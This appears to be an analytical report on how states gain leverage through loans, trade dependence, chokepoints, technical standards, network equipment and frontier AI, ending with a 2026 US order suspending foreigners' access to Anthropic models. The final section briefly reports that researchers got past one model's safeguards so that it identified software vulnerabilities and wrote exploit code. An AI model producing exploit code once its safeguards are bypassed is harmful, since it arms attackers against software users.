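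In October 2025 the United States lent to Argentina with an openly political purpose. As the peso fell before Argentina's midterm elections, the US Treasury bought pesos and offered a $20 billion swap line, which let Argentina's central bank borrow dollars against its own currency. President Trump said the United States would stop being generous if President Javier Milei's side lost. Milei's party won with about 41 percent of the vote. The threat may have swayed some voters, but it can hardly have coerced Milei, who was already Trump's closest ally in the region. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said Milei was committed to getting China out of Argentina. Yet Argentina kept its swap line with China's central bank, from which it had drawn about $5 billion, and continued to sell soybeans to China. By January 2026 it had repaid what it had drawn from the United States.

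### Where else borrowers can turn

A lender's control depends heavily on whether the borrower can replace the loan. More governments can now do so than in the early 2020s, but at high interest rates. The World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026) reports that public borrowers in developing countries issued $251 billion of bonds in 2025, nearly 35 percent more than the year before. The poorest countries paid an average of 9.4 percent interest on new bonds. According to Jones and Hameiri, Chinese loans to Sri Lanka had averaged about 2.5 percent.

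Public lenders are a cheaper alternative. International institutions such as the World Bank now provide 56 percent of net financing to developing countries, according to research by ONE Data reported in MyJoyOnline's *African nations now send more money to China than they receive*. The Lowy Institute's *2026 Pacific Aid Map* shows that Australia has overtaken China as the main source of loans and infrastructure investment in the Pacific. Rivalry between the two helps small countries in the region. Vanuatu, for example, has negotiated security agreements with both at the same time, and Chinese aid has grown during the talks.

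Laos had fewer choices than Vanuatu because its debts were larger and its government did not want the IMF's terms. Even so, money from Japan or the United States would have repaid its debts as well as money from China. Lenders compete to supply the same thing, which limits what any of them can demand. By contrast, a country that needs a particular mineral, machine or export market may have only one suitable supplier or buyer.

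## How far do trade dependence and supply chokepoints buy obedience?

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) analysed what happens when a country depends heavily on one buyer or supplier. Economists hardly noticed the book when it came out, as Eichengreen recalled in a March 2026 article, but a growing field of research on trade and power now builds on it.

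Hirschman argued that a country gains power over a trading partner when stopping the trade would hurt the partner much more. He called this the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much each side gains from the trade and how long and painful the search for another partner would be. It also depends on who earns a living from the trade, since those people will press their government to stay on good terms with the other country. His main example was Nazi Germany, which in 1938 bought about 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports, while those goods made up only about 1.5 percent of Germany's imports. Germany also often paid more than the world price for farm products, so its suppliers could not find an equally good buyer elsewhere.

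An invented example shows how the influence effect works. A small country with a GDP of $50 billion sells $6 billion of goods a year to a large country with a GDP of $3 trillion. The trade is worth 12 percent of the small country's GDP and 0.2 percent of the large one's. Then the large country bans the imports. If the small country can sell half the goods elsewhere at a 20 percent discount and cannot sell the rest, it loses $3.6 billion in the first year, or 7.2 percent of its GDP. If the large country can replace the goods at prices 10 percent higher, it loses $0.6 billion, or 0.02 percent of its GDP.

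These results depend heavily on what other buyers and suppliers each country can find. If the small country could sell 90 percent of the goods elsewhere at a 10 percent discount, its loss would fall to 2.3 percent of GDP. If the goods were instead a metal that the large country could not get elsewhere, and factories producing 5 percent of its GDP would stop without it, the ban would cost the large country 250 times as much as before. The small country would then have leverage of its own. The trade figures are the same in all three cases, so they are a poor guide to which country can threaten the other.

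Dependence did not guarantee obedience even in Hirschman's own period. Yugoslavia also relied heavily on German trade. Its government joined the Axis on 25 March 1941, but army officers overthrew it two days later, and Germany had to invade to make the country comply. Bulgaria had joined on 1 March, when German troops were already waiting across the Danube in Romania.

Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions. They find that China has unusually great power to threaten its partners' trade, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They measure how much pressure each country could apply, not what it could get by doing so.

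### Control of network hubs

Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries, but much modern commerce runs through networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner to cooperate. By their account, the United States can collect information from the internet companies on its soil but has no legal means of making them cut off another country.

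Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium through which banks around the world send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist money. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks, after the European Union made it illegal to serve them. Farrell and Newman stress that the United States needs its allies' agreement to exclude anyone in this way.

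Iran made a large concession in 2015, when it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from these and other sanctions. In 2018 President Trump left that agreement and restored American sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies with no presence in the United States. European governments protested, but most of their large companies left Iran anyway to protect their business with American banks. The United States now wanted Iran to end all uranium enrichment and retreat from its regional alliances, but Iran refused and enriched more. Financial sanctions had worked better in 2015, when Washington asked for less and offered something in return.

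Russia's exclusion was less complete. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks. The European Union spared Gazprombank because its members still needed to pay for Russian gas. Russia continued the war despite the disconnection.

### Do dependent countries obey, or do they come to agree?

Statistical studies can cover countries that nobody has openly threatened. Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2020), in *International Friends and Enemies*, examined whether countries move politically towards the trading partners they depend on. They used a trade model to estimate how much the real income of each of 119 countries would rise if China became more productive. Then they compared the change in this figure between 1980 and 2010 with the change in how similarly the country and China voted in the UN General Assembly. An increase of one standard deviation in economic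 dependence went with 0.26 standard deviations more political alignment. (A standard deviation measures how widely countries typically differ.)

Countries that already liked China might have traded more with it, so the economists used trade patterns from 1980 to isolate the part of the change in trade dependence that came from China's own growth. On their preferred measure of voting, the estimated effect more than doubled. In another test, covering pairs of countries worldwide, they used the falling cost of air travel, which increased trade most between countries separated by long sea routes. There, one standard deviation more dependence led to 0.094 standard deviations more alignment.

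This is good evidence that dependence affects foreign policy, but the effect is modest. In the simplest version of the China test, growth in dependence explains only about 5 percent of the variation in how far countries moved towards Beijing. The study also doesn't measure coercion. In its underlying model, a country supports its partner because the partner's growth makes the country richer, not because anyone threatens it.

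*Hegemony and International Alignment* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) relates UN voting to a great power's overall strength, measured on an index from 0 to 100. When American power rises by one point, other countries vote with the United States about 0.7 percentage points more often. For Chinese power, the figure is about 2.5 percentage points. But a larger Chinese share of world GDP goes with less voting alongside China. China's power and its share of world GDP have grown together, so the regression probably cannot separate their effects.

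UN votes are also a weak measure of control. About a third of them concern the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Broner and colleagues also note that since the 1960s more countries, including some of America's closest allies, have voted with China than with the United States, yet Japan and Britain, for example, were plainly not under Chinese influence in 1970.

*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures alignment using 76,849 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. In any decade, a hegemon's share of the world's new treaties is 5 to 8 percentage points larger than its population and exports would predict. This is a big difference, since even the largest powers sign only 10 to 25 percent. Countries that sign more treaties with each other also trade more, though the economists warn that this correlation may not be causal. More than a fifth of the treaties concern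 loans and finance, so a country can appear to align with a power simply by borrowing from it.

Their theory explains how a country could lose some of its freedom without being threatened. Trade is cheaper between countries with similar rules, so each country has a reason to copy the largest market's rules. Once most have done so, a country that dislikes those rules may adopt them too, because it would otherwise trade on worse terms with everyone. It then ends up worse off than if nobody had aligned. In the model, threats to stop trading benefit only hegemons of middling size, because a small one attracts too few followers and a very large one gets alignment without threats.

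Both groups of economists find convergence, some of which the smaller country may welcome, so neither shows that the larger power controls anyone. Meyer's study of the Cold War comes closer to measuring pressure, because it covers the economic rewards and punishments that the United States and the Soviet Union used on neutral countries. Rewards and punishments both shifted countries' alignment, but at a high cost to the superpowers.

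### Australia and Lithuania

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the following months, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and blocked or delayed coal, beef, lobster, timber and cotton. That November, Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen complaints, including the exclusion of Huawei from Australia's 5G networks, laws against foreign interference and hostile press coverage. If Australia had yielded on all of them, China would have gained a say in Australia's telecommunications, investment, research and defence policy.

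Australia met none of China's main demands, although China was buying close to 40 percent of its exports. Barley growers found customers in Saudi Arabia, and coal went to India and Japan. Winemakers lost almost all of a Chinese market worth about A$1.2 billion a year and could not replace it. China never restricted iron ore, Australia's biggest export, because Australia supplied about 60 percent of its ore imports. In September 2021 Australia agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, the opposite of what Beijing wanted.

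China removed the restrictions between 2023 and the end of 2024. By then a new Australian government was criticising Beijing less often in public, and it had suspended its complaints about barley and wine at the World Trade Organization (WTO) while China reviewed the tariffs. It kept the Huawei ban and the submarines. The restrictions therefore got Beijing a change of tone, but they also made coal more expensive for China and Australia more hostile to it.

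Lithuania seemed an easier target. In November 2021 it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", where most countries allow only "Taipei". To get the name changed, China withdrew its ambassador, blocked Lithuanian goods at customs and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports went to China, so the ban on direct trade did limited harm. China's pressure on German manufacturers that bought Lithuanian components was more dangerous.

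Lithuania's president soon called the name a mistake, but the government did not change it. Taiwan offered a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, and the EU took the case to the WTO. In 2023 the EU adopted a law that lets it retaliate when another state coerces a member. Lithuania could hold out partly because it belonged to a large market that China did not want to lose.

Some countries have given way. China froze relations with Norway after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo. In December 2016, to end the freeze, Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. This was a real, though vague, concession on foreign policy. There may be many other concessions that nobody can count, because a government that quietly avoids offending Beijing never has its exports blocked. Downes and Glaser raised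 the same selection problem about nuclear threats.

### Chips and rare earths

The United States first imposed chip controls to hold China back, without demanding that China do anything. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines needed to make them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls have had some success, since Chinese laboratories are still short of computing power.

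The controls became something to bargain over in 2025, after China used a chokepoint of its own. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside motors, missiles and hard drives. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Exports collapsed, and within weeks Ford had to stop making one of its cars in Chicago for lack of magnets. American rare-earth imports are worth a tiny fraction of GDP, so this was close to the hypothetical case of the metal that nobody else sells.

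The two governments then alternated between new restrictions and concessions. In May they agreed to cut tariffs, which had passed 100 percent on both sides. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China, then allowed them again in July after China promised to speed up rare-earth licences. On 29 September Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed the right to require licences for foreign products containing even traces of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

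When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend the blacklist extension for the same period. Trump also halved a 20 percent tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, and China agreed to buy American soybeans. The licensing system of April 2025 stayed in place, as did the main American chip controls. China had forced the United States to suspend a security measure, which few countries have ever done. But it had to suspend its own strongest controls in return, and neither country gained control over anything else the other did.

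Both countries' chip policies have wavered since. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much better chip than those allowed before, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials had already been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's weaker H20 so that they would use Chinese chips. Then in November 2026, when the one-year suspensions were due to end, Washington tightened its rules again by requiring licences for overseas data centres, the rule that lost Moonshot its Indonesian deal.

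Private companies complicate the use of a chokepoint. The American government controls Nvidia's exports, but every sale it forbids costs an American company money, and that company can lobby. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang spent years cultivating officials in Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that the company could keep selling to China. He resigned abruptly on 12 November 2026. Five days later, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) described his resignation as the collapse of his balancing act.

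### Malaysia's agreement with the United States

In October 2025, under the threat of high tariffs, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed a trade agreement with Trump that gave the United States much broader concessions, at least on paper. Malaysia's exports to the United States were worth 198.65 billion ringgit in 2024, about 10 percent of Malaysian GDP and less than 0.2 percent of American GDP. Opponents called the agreement an "act of surrender", according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*.

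The dispute centres on Article 5.1. The text, in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), covers cases in which the United States restricts imports from a third country and considers this relevant to its own economic or national security. Once notified, Malaysia "shall adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timeline for doing so, in order to address a "shared" concern. Other clauses reach further:

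- Malaysia must align with all unilateral American export controls in force and ensure that its companies do not undermine them.
- It must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests.
- If it signs a new trade agreement with a country that jeopardises those interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end the deal and restore the original tariff.

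Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called Article 5.1 the "most damaging clause", saying Malaysia would have to block Chinese or Russian goods whenever Washington did. The government denies this. The trade ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) argues that Malaysia need act only on concerns it shares, after discussion and under its own laws. The ministry adds that Washington gets no veto over Malaysia's other agreements, and that without a deal the US tariff would have been at least 24 percent instead of 19.

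The ministry is right about the veto, but its reading of Article 5.1 is generous. The clause lets the United States judge whether its own security is involved, and does not specify who decides whether a concern is shared. It gives Malaysia a choice about timing but mentions no right to refuse. The ministry also describes the export control provisions as cooperation, omitting the promise to align with all American export controls. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* calls the whole agreement "legally binding".

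Whether the agreement amounts to subordination depends mostly on how much Malaysia would lose by leaving it. Either country can end it with 180 days' notice. If Malaysian exporters had to absorb a tariff of 24 percent instead of 19 on everything they sold to the United States, they would lose about 10 billion ringgit a year, or 0.5 percent of GDP. At 50 percent, the highest rate the ministry mentions, they would lose about 3 percent of GDP. Malaysia could bear the smaller loss, and if Washington asked it to cut off much of its trade with China, its largest trading partner, it might accept even the larger loss instead. The terms are about as broad as they would be if Malaysia were subordinate in trade policy, but unlike the treaties Britain imposed on China, the agreement can be legally ended and is not backed by military force.

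The signed agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments certified that they had completed their legal procedures. They had not yet done so in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling removed the tariff that Malaysia had signed the agreement to reduce, and has left the agreement's future in doubt. Malaysia is still exposed, because other laws allow the president to tax particular products, and it sold the United States 56.2 billion ringgit of semiconductors in 2024. Malaysia also promised to cooperate on export controls, but this did not exempt it from the American data-centre rule of November 2026, which covers Malaysia and four other countries.

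### Why a chokepoint weakens with use

A threat to cut off supplies works best the first time, when the target has no stocks and no other source. Afterwards the target has a reason to build up stocks and develop other sources, even at prices it would have rejected before. Russia began building its own payment-messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians first proposed cutting it off from SWIFT, and China opened a system for cross-border payments in its own currency in 2015. Neither has replaced SWIFT, but in 2022 Russian banks could still send each other messages within Russia.

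Stockpiling is the quickest defence. A year's supply gives a country a year to negotiate, or to wait for the supplier's own exporters to complain. Chinese chipmakers bought foreign equipment in bulk before each new round of American controls. China's share of system sales at ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for chip-printing machines, rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024. In February 2026 the Trump administration launched a minerals stockpile with a $10 billion government loan.

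Finding a substitute takes longer. In 2010 China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a fishing captain. Japan released him, but then financed a mine in Australia, redesigned products to use less of the metals, and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. The United States did much less until its own factories ran short. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without the guarantee, China could lower its prices and bankrupt a new competitor, as low Chinese prices had helped bankrupt American producers before.

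Retaliation can be faster than either if the target controls a chokepoint of its own. China did in 2025, but Lithuania had to rely on the EU's.

All this weakens chokepoints more slowly than their critics sometimes suggest. Fifteen years after the dispute with Japan, China still refined nearly all the world's rare earths, because its plants were cheaper and most buyers preferred low prices to a secure supply. A supplier can also withhold the technology needed to replace it. China banned exports of its rare-earth processing technology in December 2023. The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of the machines needed to make advanced chips, so Chinese companies have to develop their own before they can mass-produce chips as good as Nvidia's.

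## Do technical standards and network equipment confer political power?

China can withhold rare earths because it refines nearly all of them, but it cannot withhold 5G in the same way because any manufacturer can build to its published specification. Many Western officials still fear that China will gain power by writing technical standards and selling network equipment. They conflate three powers: a company can earn royalties and win market share, a government can eavesdrop on what passes through the equipment, and whoever runs a service can switch it off.

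### How a standard is made

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers, such as a Samsung phone and an Ericsson mast, work together. The 5G standard comes from 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Engineers, mostly from companies, bring proposals to its working groups, which usually decide by consensus. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, set the performance targets for 5G and later confirmed that 3GPP's version met them.

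Countries vote on standards in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each through one member body. A draft passes if two thirds of a committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. One member runs each committee's secretariat, which manages the work but must stay neutral.

These standards are voluntary, but a phone that doesn't follow them won't connect, and under WTO rules governments must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Adopters also get locked in to suppliers. Many operators built their first 5G networks on top of their 4G ones, and the equipment for both usually had to come from the same company, so dropping Huawei meant replacing its 4G equipment too. But a shared standard makes it easier to leave a supplier, since Ericsson and Nokia build to the same specification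 as Huawei.

A standard-essential patent covers an invention that every product must use to comply with a technical standard. Its owner normally promises to license it to anyone on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. The owner can therefore charge for the patent but can rarely use it to exclude anyone willing to pay.

### Patents and committee posts

Huawei holds more 5G patent families (groups of patents on one invention) than any other company and leads in technical submissions to 3GPP, according to MLex (2026). Chinese companies hold more than 40 percent of the families declared relevant to 5G, while American, South Korean and European owners hold 15 to 20 percent each, according to LexisNexis' *2026 Global 5G Patent Ranking*. But companies declare their own patents, and the standards bodies do not check whether each one is essential to the standard. Bird & Bird's *5G patent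 leadership by country* adjusted the 2020 figures using English court data on how many of each company's patents were essential, and found that EU companies came first.

Revenue from licensing 5G patents is small for a great power. LexisNexis' *5G Patent Race 2026* (2026) estimates that 5G licensing is worth $15 billion a year. If Chinese companies collected 40 percent of that, they would earn $6 billion, or about 0.03 percent of China's GDP. They probably collect far less. Huawei reported about $630 million in licensing revenue for 2024, while the American chip designer Qualcomm earned more than $5 billion from licensing, including patents on older standards.

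Courts can also affect what foreign companies pay. On 1 May 2026 the English High Court and a court in Chongqing set worldwide royalty rates in a dispute between Samsung and the Chinese company ZTE. Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* (2026) reports that they reached different conclusions. A country with a large market can therefore try to set a worldwide price, though only for patents.

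The Chinese state is much more directly involved in setting standards than the American government. A state agency represents China in ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, and a ministry represents it in the ITU, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. The American member of ISO is a private non-profit, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

China's gains in committee posts look large or small depending on the measure. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) finds that China has become the most active participant in ISO and the IEC, and that its leadership posts have increased between fivefold and seventeenfold over a few decades. But its share of ISO secretariats rose only from 7 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2022, according to Compass Lexecon's *China's Evolution in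 International Standardization*. An official quoted in Cheng's *China deepens standards cooperation* (2025) said that China still led only around 10 percent of ISO's technical committees in July 2025. China is therefore underrepresented relative to its share of world output, which is about 17 percent.

SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025) credits China with driving 69 international standards in five years through the joint ISO and IEC committee on computing, whose subjects include AI. ANSI's list of recent developments includes seven Chinese standards on connecting AI agents and the launch of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. American companies have moved faster outside the committees. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. Anyone can use it for free,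 so Anthropic earns no royalties and cannot easily withhold it. Committee posts therefore do not reliably show whose technology AI companies use.

There is no well-documented case of a state changing an unrelated policy because of a standard it had adopted. The Soviet Union chose France's colour television system in 1965, and most of its allies followed, but this gave France no say in Soviet domestic or foreign policy. The reverse, where politics changes a standard, has been more common. In 2004, for example, China gave in to American pressure and shelved a plan to require its own encryption standard in every Wi-Fi device sold there.

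A standard could have a slower effect that is harder to detect. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. Adopting such standards could make Chinese surveillance systems easier to buy, but each government would still decide whether to buy one and how to use it.

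### Crypto AG

Governments have gained more power from eavesdropping than from royalties. For decades, governments around the world encrypted their messages with machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. According to the Crypto Museum, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each secretly bought half of the company in June 1970, and the CIA became the sole owner in 1994. The two agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes. The public learned the full story only from *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020), which drew on a leaked CIA history of the operation.

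*Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, says that over sixty countries bought the machines, while Daily Sabah (2020) puts the number at about 120. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. According to the CIA history, roughly 40 percent of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s came from the machines.

The United States read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, but Iran still held the hostages for 444 days. In 1982 Washington helped Britain in the Falklands War by passing it decoded Argentine messages. The machines gave the manufacturer's owners an advantage in war and negotiation, as telegraph cables had given Britain, but did not let them control the customers' policies. The owners also had to hide what they knew, because customers who became suspicious could buy other machines.

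### Huawei and "safe cities"

Chinese law has required organisations to support state intelligence work since 2017, so Huawei could hardly refuse a request from Beijing. There is little public evidence that it has spied through its equipment. British security officials who examined its products reported serious software defects in 2019, but did not think the Chinese state had caused them. In 2020 American officials told allies that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through interfaces meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no proof.

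The most specific accusation concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. Le Monde reported in 2018 that the building's computers had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Huawei had supplied some of the equipment, but no one has shown that it took part, and both Huawei and China deny the story. The lack of proof is not very reassuring, since Crypto AG's customers had no proof for decades either. A government can also spy through equipment it did not sell. By 2024 Chinese hackers had broken into several large American telephone companies whose networks used little or no Huawei equipment.

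Huawei also sells "safe city" systems, which connect street cameras, facial recognition and police control rooms. In 2019 the Washington think tank CSIS counted 73 agreements for these systems in 52 countries. That year the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing had directed this or knew of it. If the report is right, the technology strengthened both governments against their own citizens and might have made them more dependent on Huawei, but it did not give China control over them.

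The clearest political effect of Huawei's equipment came from American efforts to remove it. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May the United States, which had for years wanted Britain to exclude Huawei, cut the company off from chips made with American technology. This led Britain in July to order operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. British officials said they could no longer vouch for products built with substitute chips.

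### The prosecutor's email

The risk of a foreign government switching off a service became a political issue in Europe in 2025. That February, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and a former defence minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

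In a statement that month, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official but said it had never stopped its services to the court. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the court had made the decision. When an MP suggested that Microsoft had to follow the sanction, he answered "We did", then added that the court switches its own users on and off. Krytyka Polityczna's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (2026) cites Dutch press reports that Microsoft told the court what to do, and that all of the court's email could otherwise have been at risk.

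These versions of events are compatible. The court itself may have disabled the account because it feared losing the rest. If so, Microsoft's denial is accurate but gives other customers little reassurance.

By September 2026 the court had replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product, and had paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted its payroll, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Other systems may be harder to replace. The University of Reading's *ICC stops use of Microsoft* reported in 2025 that the court's evidence platform also ran in partnership with Microsoft, and that it was unclear whether the switch would include that platform.

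On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court and gave American companies six months to wind down their business with it (Lee 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). Washington seems to have made an exception for software. A Treasury licence issued the same day lets American IT companies continue to serve the court, with no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik of a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. The State Department told the newspaper that it often grants exemptions that serve American economic and security interests.

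Banking was the more urgent problem. In early November the Dutch government had only weeks to secure the court's international payments, according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). The court's president responded to the sanctions by promising that the court would carry out its full mandate, so the United States has seriously harmed the court without yet winning a concession.

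European governments have reacted unevenly. Britain declined to comment on the email case in July 2025, citing Microsoft's denial. Schleswig-Holstein, a German state, finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software that October. In January 2026 France said its civil servants would switch from Microsoft Teams and Zoom to a French video service by 2027. Most European governments still rely heavily on Microsoft. The company has promised to fight for its government customers in American courts, and it offers a cloud service that can run disconnected for a time. These measures might delay the effect of an American order, but Microsoft would have to obey if it lost in court.

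A company can also cut off a customer without an order from its government. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry (Microsoft, 2025), after The Guardian reported that Israel was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The American government, Israel's closest ally, had not asked Microsoft to do this.

### Ukraine and Starlink

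Ukraine has relied on a foreign internet service to defend itself. As Russia invaded in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems that connected Ukrainian users to the satellite company Viasat. Within days, Elon Musk's company SpaceX activated its satellite internet service, Starlink, in Ukraine, and the army came to depend on it to direct drones and artillery.

Musk could then limit what Ukraine's army did. In September 2022 he refused to activate coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown that month in areas Ukraine was trying to retake. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026 SpaceX limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, and Russian units that had been using smuggled ones lost their connections.

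The American government may have used Starlink as a threat too. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access unless it signed a minerals deal. Musk denied this. Ukraine signed in April, on better terms than Washington had first offered. In March Trump had also suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week, until Ukraine accepted his proposed 30-day ceasefire. That was a coerced concession, but Ukraine continued to reject demands that it give up territory it still held.

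Replacing Starlink will take Europe years. The EU plans its own network, IRIS², with about 290 satellites at a cost of €10.6 billion, and expects it to begin full service around 2030 or later. Starlink had thousands of satellites in orbit by 2025.

### Building an alternative to GPS

Satellite navigation shows how long it takes to escape this kind of dependence. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own. Europeans worried that in a crisis it could degrade the signal again or cut it off. In 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without its own system Europe would become a vassal, first in science and technology and then in industry and the economy.

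The Pentagon lobbied against Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, because an enemy might use its signals in a war. EU governments approved it anyway in March 2002. Two years later they agreed to change its planned signals so that American forces could jam them without jamming their own GPS signals. Galileo began its first services in December 2016. By then it had cost about €10 billion, roughly three times the early estimates. That averages less than €1 billion a year, a small fraction of one percent of the EU's output.

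China began work on its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. Chinese officers later blamed a loss of GPS signals for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996, although no one has confirmed this. China completed worldwide coverage in June 2020, after 26 years and at an estimated cost of $10 billion.

Europe and China paid for their own satellite systems, Galileo and BeiDou, as insurance against the United States switching off the civilian GPS signal worldwide, which it has never done. Both systems broadcast civilian signals to everyone free of charge, and most new phones can use them alongside GPS, so they also protect countries that could not have afforded their own satellites.

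## What leverage does control of frontier AI give today, and can dependent countries limit it?

In June 2026, the United States ordered an American company to cut off every foreigner from its two newest models. Europeans had earlier feared being cut off from GPS in the same way. The order lasted eighteen days, and it is the first real evidence of how much leverage control of frontier AI gives over countries that rely on it.

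### Eighteen days in June

In early April 2026, Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, began sharing a model called Claude Mythos Preview with only about 50 organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important code. It kept the model from the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

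A week later Anthropic released two newer models that share an underlying system. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few of the security partners. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

Later accounts disagree about what the letter required, but Anthropic's own documents show that the government banned only foreigners from using the models and that the company withdrew them worldwide because it could not comply in any other way. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. (American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California as an export.) *Redeploying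 Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. According to Anthropic, the order did not affect any of its other models, which would include Mythos Preview, the model it had offered abroad ten days earlier.

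Washington acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, a Chinese company could still provide foreigners with the ability that had alarmed Washington.

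On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model. The government had approved each partner by name, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI described this as a limited preview at the government's request, which is milder than the legal order Anthropic received. On the same day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July, after the administration had cleared it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

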